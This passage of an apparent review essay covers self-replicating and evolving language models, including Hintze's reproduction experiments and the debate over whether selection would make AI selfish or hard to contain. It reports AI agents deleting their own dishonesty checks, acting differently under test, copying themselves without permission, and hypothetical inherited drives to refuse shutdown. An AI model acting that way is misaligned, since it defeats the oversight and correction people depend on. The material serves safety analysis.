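The main objection to all these experiments is that language models have already been trained on a vast amount of writing about human culture. When agents on a grid write a constitution, or an agent on an island builds a heart out of cubes, the model may be repeating patterns from that training in a new setting. This would explain why so many behaviours appear so quickly, but it would also mean that what the model learned before the run limits how much new behaviour can emerge. *TerraLingua* itself attributes the rarity of aggression partly to training that makes models cooperative.

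Cloos and colleagues answer that replay can't be the whole explanation, because their agents learned things about an unfamiliar island that helped them later. The evidence supports this, since no human text could have told the agents which techniques worked in that simulator, and the deletion tests show that the agents used what they found. But bowling, constellations and controlled experiments were all in the training data, and an agent can learn new facts about an island by using familiar methods of investigation.

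A fairer test would measure how surprising an artifact is to the same frozen model, with and without the history of the run. Suppose the researchers collect artifacts from early and late in a run and calculate the model's surprise in bits per word. The results might look like this:

| What is happening | Early artifacts, no history | Late artifacts, no history | Late artifacts, with history |
|---|---|---|---|
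| Replay of familiar culture | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Drift into noise | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| New development | 4 | 9 | 3 |

New development should be hard to predict from the initial prompt but easy to predict from the run's history. If late artifacts are no more surprising than early ones given only the prompt, the model could have written them at the start. If they are surprising even given the history, they may be gibberish. These criteria are close to the novelty and learnability conditions that Hughes and colleagues proposed, with the agents' own model as the observer. Names and map coordinates are also hard to predict without the history but don't represent new ideas, so the researchers would first have to replace them with neutral labels.

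A private code could pass this test without making its users more capable, so usefulness needs a separate test. Researchers could start new populations on an unfamiliar map and give each a set of artifacts from step 500, 1,500 or 3,000 of an earlier run. A second group of populations would get a guide of the same length that the same model wrote from the rules alone, and a third would get artifacts chosen at random from unrelated runs. Like the shadow populations in activity statistics, the third group would provide a baseline, in this case for how much of the benefit comes from having any text to read.

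If the guide works as well as the artifacts from step 3,000, the earlier population added nothing useful beyond what the model could have written without it. If the artifacts from step 3,000 work better than the guide and every other set, the population has produced knowledge that carries over to a new place. Repeating the comparison over longer runs would show whether the advantage keeps growing or levels off once the agents have worked out the rules of their world.

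## Language models that reproduce themselves

The language models described so far rewrote programs or controlled agents while their own weights stayed fixed. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) asked whether the model itself can evolve.

Researchers already use outside programs to evolve language models. *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a program that blends the weights of several models, mutates the results and keeps the best. *Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) presents software for evolving such blends on consumer graphics cards without further training. The models in these populations don't copy themselves; the outside program copies them, as in other genetic algorithms. *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models* (Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues) describes prompts that lead any model receiving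 them to answer with a similar prompt, so the text replicates but the model doesn't. In Hintze's experiments, the model's own output produces the next model.

### What a model can pass on

A language model's abilities depend on its weights, which are numbers in a file. Copying the file produces an identical model, so parent and child do equally well in the same conditions. The copies can multiply, but they don't vary, so Lewontin's first condition fails and selection has nothing to act on. Hintze compares five modes of reproduction:

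| Mode | What the child inherits | Where variation arises | Cost of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | Exact weights | Nowhere | Copying a file |
| Retraining from a genome | The text of a program | Errors as the parent writes out the text | Training a small network |
| Mutating the weights | Slightly altered weights | Random changes by the parent's program | Copying a file |
| Teaching | The text of a program and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors as the parent writes out the text | Billions of tokens and days of computing |
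| Copying and fine-tuning | Weights and a collection of training texts | Changes to the training texts | One round of further training |

Hintze tested retraining, mutating the weights and teaching. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the ancestors and the code, and ran the experiments. Hintze checked the results.

### Retraining from a genome

*Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (Shvartzman and Ram, 2024) describes a forerunner of the retraining mode. Each of the 1,000 networks had a 100-bit genome, which a separate network translated into a design. Every new network learned to recognise handwritten digits and to copy genomes, and its mistakes in copying its own genome became mutations. Over 6,000 generations, the population adapted and its mutation rate evolved. Shvartzman and Ram had trained the translating network so that small changes to a genome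 usually had little or no effect on the design.

Hintze's genomes are ordinary program text, which tolerates errors much less well. They reproduce as follows:

1. The environment runs the genome, a program that builds a small language model and trains it to reproduce the genome's own text.
2. The trained model writes out the text. It picks each character at random according to the probabilities it has learned, so it occasionally picks a wrong one.
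3. The result is the child's genome, which the environment runs in turn.

As in von Neumann's design, the same description serves first as instructions and then as text to copy. The first ancestor had about 1.2 million adjustable numbers and a genome of 1,791 characters. Over three generations, 43 of its 60 offspring were exact copies, and the other 17 all had fatal mutations. Hintze then added text that the program ignores. A harmless mutation appeared in that text, and all 20 of the mutant's children inherited it.

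Selection can't improve a population gradually if every mutation either is fatal or has no effect. Hintze therefore added 48 lines of simple sums, whose totals determine settings such as the network's width and learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training). The program skips any line it can't read, so damage to a line shifts a setting slightly and leaves the program working. Hintze deliberately made this ancestral program copy itself inaccurately, and only 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies.

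A hundred of its descendants then competed. In each generation, every organism got a budget of 40 trillion calculations, of which it used C trillion to train its own network. Each offspring cost another trillion, so the number of offspring was:

k = (40 − C) / 1, rounded down

The ancestor used 15.6 trillion on training and could therefore have 24 offspring. The environment drew the next 100 organisms at random from all the offspring without scoring them, so this is implicit selection. After 16 generations, 92 per cent of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations accounted for the change:

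| Organism | Change | Training cost, in trillions of calculations | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | – | 15.6 | 2 of 24 |
| Mutant in generation 2 | Wider network | 18.5 | 12 of 21 |
| Its descendant in generation 3 | Higher learning rate | 14.5 | 21 of 25 |

Each mutation joined two lines of sums into one that the program couldn't read. The wider network took more resources to train and reduced the number of offspring, but it spread because many more of them were exact copies. If copying errors are independent, their rate fell from about one in 950 characters to about one in 33,000.

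Much of this gain came from removing a handicap that Hintze had built in, although the evolved networks also copied more accurately than the original ancestor, whose accuracy was 72 per cent. In an earlier run, Hintze had chosen parents by how little training they used. A mutant that barely trained its network filled 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17, and the population died out in the next generation because the mutant's offspring couldn't reproduce.

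### What a lineage keeps and what it loses

Hintze followed single lineages, in which the fittest child always replaced its parent, to see what happens to abilities other than copying. One genome carried a short story that had no effect on the program. Selection favoured accurate copying that used few calculations, and over the run the number of calculations per copy fell from 60 trillion to 2.6 billion. Two deletions shortened the story from 2,141 characters to 1,282, and errors gradually changed its meaning.

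This lineage also lost its attention layer, which lets a language model use context by relating each piece of text to earlier ones. A network that writes only one fixed text doesn't need this layer, because a table of which character goes where is enough. Selection for copying with fewer resources therefore removed it. A mutant of von Neumann's machine would similarly benefit from dropping its extra device.

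Another genome carried 100 facts, and its network had learned to answer a question about each. The answers did not affect selection. After 300 steps, errors had altered 26 of the facts, and the lineage answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly.

A third genome carried a controller for a simple game in which an agent with four sensors and a blind spot has to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The agent can't tell them apart from a single sensor reading, so it needs memory to play perfectly. The controller is a table with 64 entries, one for each combination of sensor readings and memory. The network was trained to vary about four entries in each child and to copy everything else accurately.

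Selection for the game score raised the lineage's success rate from 47.5 per cent of trials to 80 per cent in eight steps, above the 77.5 per cent that the best controller without memory can reach. At step 107, after 75 minutes on one graphics processor, the controller succeeded in every trial. Other parts of the genome deteriorated, including the part that produced the variation. From step 97, that part could no longer write three of the twelve letters that controllers use.

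The controllers adapted to an outside task, but the language model contributed little to this. The environment read the controller directly from the genome, so the language model never played the game. When Hintze ran the same selection procedure with an ordinary program making the mutations, the controllers improved about as fast.

### Mutating the weights directly

Retraining takes a lot of computation, so Hintze tried letting organisms pass on their weights. Each organism's weights produce a program that copies those weights, changes a few at random and saves the result as the child. The program also contains a controller for the block game. The child inherits only the weights and produces its own version of the program.

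Every population had 100 organisms, each with 10,761 weights, and an ancestor that handled 40 of 80 trials correctly. An organism with a working program and c correct trials had a fitness of 1.2ᶜ, so each additional success raised its expected number of children by 20 per cent. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations:

| Chance that a weight changes | Average changes per child | Mean accuracy at the end, in per cent | Best population, in per cent |
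|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.08 | 57 | 65 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 0.32 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.11 | 60 | 77 |
| 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 57 | 68 |

Most of the improvement came early, and even the best population's average stayed just below the score possible without memory. Meanwhile, more and more organisms produced programs that didn't work. At the highest mutation rate, 75 populations died out, half of them by about generation 1,300. At the next-highest rate, 12 died out.

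Biologists call this a mutational meltdown, in which harmful mutations accumulate faster than selection can remove them, until too few organisms can reproduce. Here about 70 per cent of the program was code for reproducing, so a mutation to the program was more likely to damage that code than to improve the controller. In the retrained lineage, variation had mostly stayed within the controller.

### Why selection can switch mutation off

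Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate stopped changing. In each, a mutation in the weights led organisms to write a program whose mutation step no longer worked, so for 20 generations every child had exactly the same weights as its parent.

Such a mutant takes over because it avoids harmful mutations. If new mutations leave one in ten of an ordinary organism's children unable to reproduce, a lineage that copies itself exactly grows by a factor of 1/0.9, or 1.11, relative to the others in every generation. After 50 generations, its relative size has increased about 190-fold. A mutating lineage can keep up only by finding improvements, about one every two generations if each gives a 20 per cent gain. Exact copiers therefore win once improvements become rare, even though they can no longer improve themselves.

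Selection also lowers mutation rates in living things, but chance and the resources accurate copying requires keep the rate above zero. Language models have no such limit and can make exact copies. Hintze gave a fitness of zero to any child identical to its parent, and all 80 populations tested this way died out.

Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues (2025), in *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves*, had more success by setting an artificial minimum on variation. Their networks generate mutations for their own copies and pass on the size of those mutations. The researchers also add a little random noise to every child, whatever mutation size it inherits, so variation can't disappear and the inherited size can rise again. When they reversed the controls twice in a pole-balancing task, the population recovered a perfect score each time in all ten runs. In a walking task, variation fell sharply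 after each breakthrough.

Their networks were safer to mutate because a separate procedure copied each parent before adding the changes, so a bad mutation couldn't damage the copying. Parents were also selected using an outside score. The comparison suggests that a lasting source of variation helps if it doesn't break reproduction, but in this system the researchers supplied both the mutations and the separate copying procedure.

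### Whether large models would tolerate mutation better

Hintze's weight-copying networks were tiny, and real language models may respond differently to random changes. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that changes that improve a model at some task are extremely rare for small models but common for large, well-trained ones. Its method selects the best of many altered models and combines their answers by voting.

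In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains but questioned the explanation. On most reasoning tasks, they did as well or better when they left the weights unchanged and instead added a random bias to the model's output scores. They attribute the gains to varied answers combined with selection and voting. Better results from a vote among mutated models therefore don't show that any one of them would make a better parent.

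Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found a more direct obstacle. They trained models of seven billion parameters by scoring 30 randomly altered copies and then moving the original towards the average of the alterations, weighted by score. For most of the training, nearly all the copies did worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. Each alteration contains a small useful part and a lot of noise. In their simplified mathematical model, averaging over N copies preserves the useful part and divides the noise by √N, or about 5.5 for 30 copies. Following only the best of the 30, with its alteration scaled down, worked less well.

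In a lineage of self-copying models, each child would inherit one whole mutation, because no outside program would average the mutations of many children. At the mutation size that worked best for this training method, almost every child would be worse than its parent. Smaller mutations did produce some better children, so a large model might still evolve this way, though probably slowly. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that building a model from scratch by averaging mutations requires large populations, which makes it harder still.

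### Teaching a child model

For the teaching experiment, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, far too much text to fit in a genome, so the child has to learn from texts that the parent produces.

The child starts with the parent's design and random weights. At each point in a text, it learns to match the probability the parent gave to every possible next token. At intervals it also trains on the genome, the program that starts the process. Hintze first had to train the parent to reproduce this genome, because a model of this size couldn't write one. The smallest model that wrote a working genome was 45 times larger, and that genome was for the simpler retraining mode.

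After two billion tokens, the child recovered 36 per cent of its parent's margin over chance on seven benchmarks. On a test with four choices per question, guessing scores 25 per cent. If the parent scores 65, its margin is 40 points, and a child that recovers 36 per cent of it scores about 39. Other tests gave similar results:

| Test | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
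| Attempts at easy programming tasks that passed, in per cent | 81 | 39 |
| Attempts at medium programming tasks that passed, in per cent | 64 | 14 |
| Attempts at hard programming tasks that passed, in per cent | 34 | 0 |

The child copied the genome much better. Of 16 genomes it wrote, 13 worked and 11 were exact copies. It had therefore inherited almost all of the ability to reproduce, but only part of what makes a language model useful. Hintze also trained one grandchild on 100 million tokens, and none of its offspring worked. A first-generation child with the same amount of training had failed too, so this result mainly shows that 100 million tokens are too few.

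### The cost of a population

Training a child on two billion tokens takes about two days on an H200, a data-centre processor, or three days on a consumer graphics card. Renting the H200 for that time costs $100 to $200. Hintze's fitted curves suggest that a child trained on ten billion tokens would answer 57 of the factual questions. Nobody has trained one, but at the measured speeds it would take about 10 days on an H200 or 16 on the consumer card.

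One generation of 100 such children would take 1,600 days, or almost four and a half years, on one consumer card. Sixteen generations, the length of the retraining experiment, would take about 70 years. With 100 cards in parallel, the same sixteen generations would take about eight and a half months. On rented H200s, each generation would cost $50,000 to $100,000, so all sixteen would cost $0.8 million to $1.6 million, plus any testing.

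A large company could afford that, though an amateur couldn't, so price alone doesn't rule out the experiment. The poor quality of the copies is a bigger problem, and an accurate copy would cost far more. Training Qwen3-0.6B originally took roughly 10²³ calculations, several billion times as many as training one of the small networks in the retraining experiment.

### Model collapse

Another problem with repeated teaching is model collapse, a decline in performance over generations of models trained on the output of earlier models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) names three sources of error that build up. A finite sample misses some of what the parent could produce, the child's network may be unable to represent everything in the sample, and training may not find the best weights the network allows. According to the review, collapse usually appears within a few generations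 if each round includes too little fresh real data.

Rare knowledge is especially likely to be lost. If a fact appears in one of every million texts that a parent writes, and the child learns from a million of them, there is a 37 per cent chance that the child never sees the fact. Even if every child that learned the fact repeated it as often as its parent did, only about one such fact in ten would survive five generations. Hintze's method reduces this loss somewhat, because the child also learns about words that the parent nearly chose. But if each child recovered only 36 per cent of its parent's margin, a grandchild would have 13 per cent of the original margin and a great-grandchild 5 per cent.

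Researchers don't fully agree about how to define collapse or how to prevent it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it by comparing a model's error with the error it would have after training on the same amount of natural data, whereas other definitions require the model to become useless. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one analysis in which a large enough share of real data limits the damage and another in which collapse persists even when real data is mixed in. *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a training method that delays collapse but doesn't prevent it, tolerating more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse begins.

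Selection could slow the decline by favouring children that happened to retain more, but it couldn't restore a fact that every child had lost. The lineage would need a source of information other than its own writing to recover it.

### Copying the weights and training the copy further

The remaining route avoids most of these losses. A model would copy its weights exactly, so the child would start with all of its parent's abilities. The parent would then fine-tune the copy (train it a little further) on a collection of texts that each generation inherits and changes. Hintze points to models that write their own fine-tuning data and to populations in which fine-tuning serves as mutation, but knows of no system in which the texts themselves are inherited, mutated and selected.

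Hintze calls this Lamarckian self-modification, after the idea that offspring inherit what their parents acquired, and doesn't count it as Darwinian evolution. That distinction seems too sharp, because if the texts vary and influence how many copies a model leaves, they meet Lewontin's conditions, which allow inheritance through culture.

A lineage can also improve by passing on acquired information, without changing the weights. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that in Anthropic's tests, notes inherited over five generations raised a small model's success rate from 45 to 84 per cent.

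Selection could still silence the variation that fine-tuning produces. A model that skipped fine-tuning would reproduce faster and keep all its parent's abilities, so exact copiers would take over unless the new training texts regularly helped a child leave more copies. Testing this would require long runs in which models could stop changing their texts or skip the training. A fixed set of outside tasks would show whether the lineages that kept changing also became more capable.

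## What selection favours when nobody chooses the survivors

Nearly all the populations described so far lived on computers that researchers could switch off. The original idea is to release the machines, so that nobody decides which of them multiply. How the population evolves then depends on which differences help a machine leave more copies, and even a small difference can change the outcome.

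### How small an advantage can be

Suppose a variant makes up 1 per cent of a population and leaves 5 per cent more copies per generation than its competitors. The ratio of the variant to everything else starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. If p is the variant's share after t generations:

p / (1 − p) = (1/99) × 1.05ᵗ

The variant reaches half the population when this ratio is 1, which takes ln(99)/ln(1.05), or about 94 generations. Another 94 take it to 99 per cent. Other advantages give:

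| Extra copies per generation | Generations from 1 per cent to half |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 462 |
| 5 per cent | 94 |
| 20 per cent | 25 |
| 100 per cent | 7 |

The formula leaves out luck, which matters most when a variant is new. If the number of offspring varies at random around its average, a single copy of a variant with a 5 per cent advantage has only about a 9 per cent chance of founding a lasting lineage. So most useful variants disappear, but a large population keeps producing new ones.

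How long 94 generations take depends on the replicator. A program that copies itself every hour takes about four days. A small language model that needs two days to teach a child model, as in Hintze's experiment, would take about six months. If each generation is a new AI product and a company releases one every six months, the same change takes 47 years.

The calculation applies to AI systems only if their differences are heritable. By the reasoning behind the error threshold, a 5 per cent advantage disappears if one copy in twenty loses the useful trait. The trait also has to stay useful for many generations, since a 5 per cent advantage raises the variant's share only from 1 to 1.6 per cent in ten generations. Every copy also needs computing time, memory and electricity, and if copies can get these only from people, people still control which copies reproduce.

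### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, asked when AI systems would meet conditions like these and what would then evolve. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist known for his work on major transitions. They call AI evolvable if its components, its learning rules and the conditions of its use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish two scenarios:

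- In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. A company that tests a hundred variants of an agent and keeps the best one is a breeder.
- In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment. An agent spreads because it finds computers to run on and avoids deletion, whether or not anyone wants it.

These scenarios largely match imposed and implicit selection, but they also depend on who controls reproduction. In Tierra, for example, nobody scored the programs, but Ray could stop them at any time.

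Müller and colleagues doubt that breeders of AI would stay in control. Farmers have bred cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait helps the organism escape the farm. AI developers select for cognitive ability, the trait that lets people control other species.

They also warn that any imperfect attempt to contain an evolving system selects for ways around it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a clean-up deletes 99 per cent of ordinary copies of a rogue program but only half the copies of a rare variant that hides better. Each clean-up then multiplies the ratio of variant to ordinary copies by 50. If the variant starts as one copy in a thousand, it makes up about 5 per cent of the survivors after one clean-up and 71 per cent after two, though the total population is much smaller by then.

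None of this requires great intelligence. *Evolvable AI* treats human-level ability as an arbitrary threshold and argues that it matters more whether a system is complex enough to evolve further complexity. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more intelligent than itself. The summary adds that AI could evolve faster than living things because it can pass on what it has learned and deliberately improve its own design, instead of relying on chance mutations.

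### Would selection make AI selfish?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, had already argued that competition between companies and between armies would favour AI agents that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. For example, if one company lets its agents act without approval and gets its work done faster, its rivals have a reason to copy it. Lecture slides by Hendrycks, *Introduction to ML Safety* (2024), break the argument into three steps:

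1. Evolution by natural selection produces selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may become a dominant force in the development of AI.
3. Future AI agents will therefore have selfish tendencies, which will erode human control.

Behaviour is "selfish" if it spreads the agent's own information at the expense of others. It doesn't require malice. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, imagine an AI manager that lays off thousands of workers without necessarily believing it has done anything wrong.

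There is an obvious gap between the argument's second step, that selection *may* dominate, and its third, about what agents *will* be like. The argument also rests on the assumption that selection in a market resembles selection in the wild, which Boudry and Friederich dispute in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more. They compare AI to domesticated animals such as dogs, which descend from wolves and were selected by people for docility. Customers and regulators mostly want AI that is helpful and obedient, so on this view selection favours the opposite of selfishness.

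Müller and colleagues answered that nobody has central control over this breeding, since anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. A company may select for docility, but a social platform may then select for whatever holds people's attention, and criminals for skill at breaking into computers. Boudry, a philosopher, replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners with different tastes produced many kinds of crop and dog, so he thinks varied selection makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on selfishness. If criminals breed a harmful system, he argues, the harm still comes from their intentions.

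Boudry argues that intelligence need not undermine control, citing chess programs, which have become far stronger than any person without becoming harder to control. The example shows that greater ability doesn't automatically bring a drive to escape. But it is weaker evidence about agents that write code and use the internet, because they can act on the machinery that controls them, while a chess program can only choose moves on a board.

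Müller and colleagues add in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so tests can miss rare disasters. If a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have about a 90 per cent chance of revealing no failures, while a million uses would produce about ten. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts this risk but notes that breeders worked the same way for millennia, choosing dogs by how they looked and behaved without knowing any genetics.

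The two sides agree on more than they appear to in this exchange. Boudry thinks self-replicating AI agents will probably get loose at some point, expects them to be very hard to eradicate, and supports a ban on releasing them. He doubts they would destroy humanity, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and decades of computer viruses have led to an arms race instead of a catastrophe. He admits that humans are an awkward exception, since they drove several large animals to extinction, but he answers that loose AI agents would face competition from well-behaved ones.

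### What a simple market selected for

Domestication protects people only from traits that somebody notices and selects against. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) showed how another trait can change along with the one that earns money. They ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and, in each round, got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task, so the prompt served as the genome.

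Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, while the other had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for every token of output. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program removed it, picked one of the five most profitable survivors as a parent, and had the model rewrite the parent's prompt for a new agent.

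These prices mean that an agent breaks even at 80 per cent accuracy in the first market and at 100 tokens per answer in the second. At the start, agents in both markets lost a little over 200 units per round on average, enough to bankrupt a typical agent in about five rounds. A control population had no money at all, and the program replaced two randomly chosen agents in every round. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times:

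| Version | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Charging agents for tokens made them use fewer tokens but left them nearly useless. The model usually needs to write out its working to get a hard sum right, so the charge worked against accuracy even though the market didn't reward wrong answers. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. Prompts in the token market came to include phrases such as "Silence is mandatory", while prompts in the other market included instructions to check calculations.

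The control matters because a language model might change prompts in a particular direction even without selection. In the control, the changes tended to make agents more accurate, although the trend was not statistically significant. Selection in the token market was therefore strong enough to reverse whatever bias the rewriting had. In eight of the market's ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder.

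No agent could have planned this outcome. Pilgrim and colleagues never told the agents about the prices or the risk of bankruptcy, and gave them no feedback or memory. They also didn't give the rules to the model that rewrote the prompts. But the researchers set both prices and controlled all reproduction, so this was a breeder scenario in which the breeders took little care over what they selected. The experiment used only one model and one kind of sum. A customer who checked the answers would also soon have left the token market.

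Agents in other systems also satisfied a rule without serving its purpose. Shkolnikov rewarded time near food with longer life and got agents that pushed constantly and ignored their sensors. The Darwin Gödel Machine, scored on honest tool use, deleted its own check for dishonesty. In Tierra, where researchers selected only for reproduction, parasites evolved. Parasites are good at what an ecosystem rewards and don't depend on a badly written rule, so nobody can fix the problem by writing a better score.

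### Evolved drives and instrumental goals

AI systems might also develop the same worrying traits without evolution. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help to achieve most goals. The AI researcher Stuart Russell's slogan for the idea is "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Researchers call aims such as self-protection and acquiring resources instrumental goals.

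Even the first machine of its kind can develop an instrumental goal if the machine can work out the consequences of being switched off. An evolved drive takes generations of selection but requires no reasoning, just as a moth with false eyes on its wings deceives birds without knowing anything about them.

A robot that protects itself only in order to fetch coffee would also behave differently from one that inherited a drive to keep running. Suppose each learns that the coffee will arrive only if it switches itself off. The first should switch off, but the second may refuse, because its ancestors left copies by staying on, whether or not the coffee arrived.

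Boudry thinks people who fear AI often confuse the two. Evolved creatures have drives that persist across situations and serve a self, he argues, whereas a program's goals are narrow and depend on its task. He considers the instrumental argument weak and speculative. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a magazine version of his case, says the instrumental argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation fit together. But his claim that language models do nothing unless someone asks fits a chatbot better than an agent that a program keeps prompting for 30 hours.

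Selection can also act on a behaviour that began with reasoning. An agent might copy itself to another computer because this helps with its task. If the copies differ and go on copying themselves after the task is over, selection will favour those that copy themselves best, and copying can change from a means to an end into an inherited drive.

### Whether present systems meet the conditions

Parts of the ecosystem scenario already exist. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit instruction, and others in which models copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. They say this self-replication is "not yet a consequence of evolution", though it could make the ecosystem scenario possible.

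Evolution requires more than copying, and exact copies of a model's weights don't evolve. Differences in the agents' prompts would be enough variation, as the arithmetic market shows, but the agents would also have to pass those differences on through many generations without a researcher running the program. They would need to steal computing power or pay for it, and the OpenLife agents couldn't earn enough to pay.

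*Evolvable AI* acknowledges that people still maintain today's systems and that deployment rules limit open-ended evolution, according to The Brighter Side of News article *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. Present AI systems therefore don't meet the conditions for the ecosystem scenario. The large collections of public models that people copy, merge and retrain do have variation, heredity and selection, but people do most of the selecting. The incidents of 2026 in which AI agents acted outside their tests were not evolution either, because the agents' behaviour did not come from generations of self-copying variants under selection.

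### Safety and the room to evolve

Most proposals are meant to break the cycle of copying, variation and selection before it can run by itself. Müller and colleagues want people to approve any step an AI system takes to deploy or host itself, and to keep records of where modified and merged models come from. They also want routine tests that penalize deception. Their institute's summary says that control over reproduction must be central and complete. Hendrycks suggests designing agents' intrinsic motivations carefully, limiting what agents may do, and creating institutions that encourage cooperation.

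In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) object that regulators can't apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone defines how to measure it. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that examines the whole system around a model.

One useful measurement would be the average number of working copies that each copy makes before someone shuts it down. If the average is 0.8, a hundred escaped agents will produce about 400 more and then die out. But a shrinking population can still be dangerous, because each copying may introduce a mutation that pushes the average above 1. If that happens once in 10,000 copyings, there is a 4 per cent chance that at least one of the 400 copies will be such a mutant. At an average of 0.95, the same hundred agents would produce about 1,900 copies before dying out, and the risk would be 17 per cent.

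Shkolnikov wants agents to have adaptive drives and proposes putting a boundary around the drive instead of fixing its content. The drive could change what an agent attempts, but an outside authority would decide which attempts go ahead. The boundary would also protect the agent's observations, stored state, and feedback on the results of its actions. Nobody has tested this design, including Shkolnikov, whose experiment did not include it.

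A participant in a forum exchange, *Deconfusing AI and evolution*, argues that reliable constraints imposed in advance limit how well a system can adapt to a complex world. Another finds this plausible but asks where the trade-off between constraint and adaptability lies, which nobody has measured. Conflicts that a cautious designer would want to prevent can also be productive. The Brighter Side of News reports that in Avida, contests between hosts and parasites repeatedly led to more complex functions.

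Requiring human approval for every new variant would reduce novelty the most. At ten minutes each, a reviewer could check the 80 agents from a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine in less than two working days, but checking the 580 million reproductions in a single run of Geb would take about 11,000 years. A sealed computer with a fixed budget avoids this problem, because any variant can run inside it and people need to inspect only what they take out.

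Inspection works less well once its results affect which lineages continue. If researchers delete every population that fails a safety test and restart from those that pass, the test becomes part of the environment. Selection favours anything that passes, including programs that behave differently when tested, as some of the Z80 programs did. Researchers could keep a second test that they don't use to decide what to copy, but it would stop being independent once they responded to a failure by switching to a different lineage.
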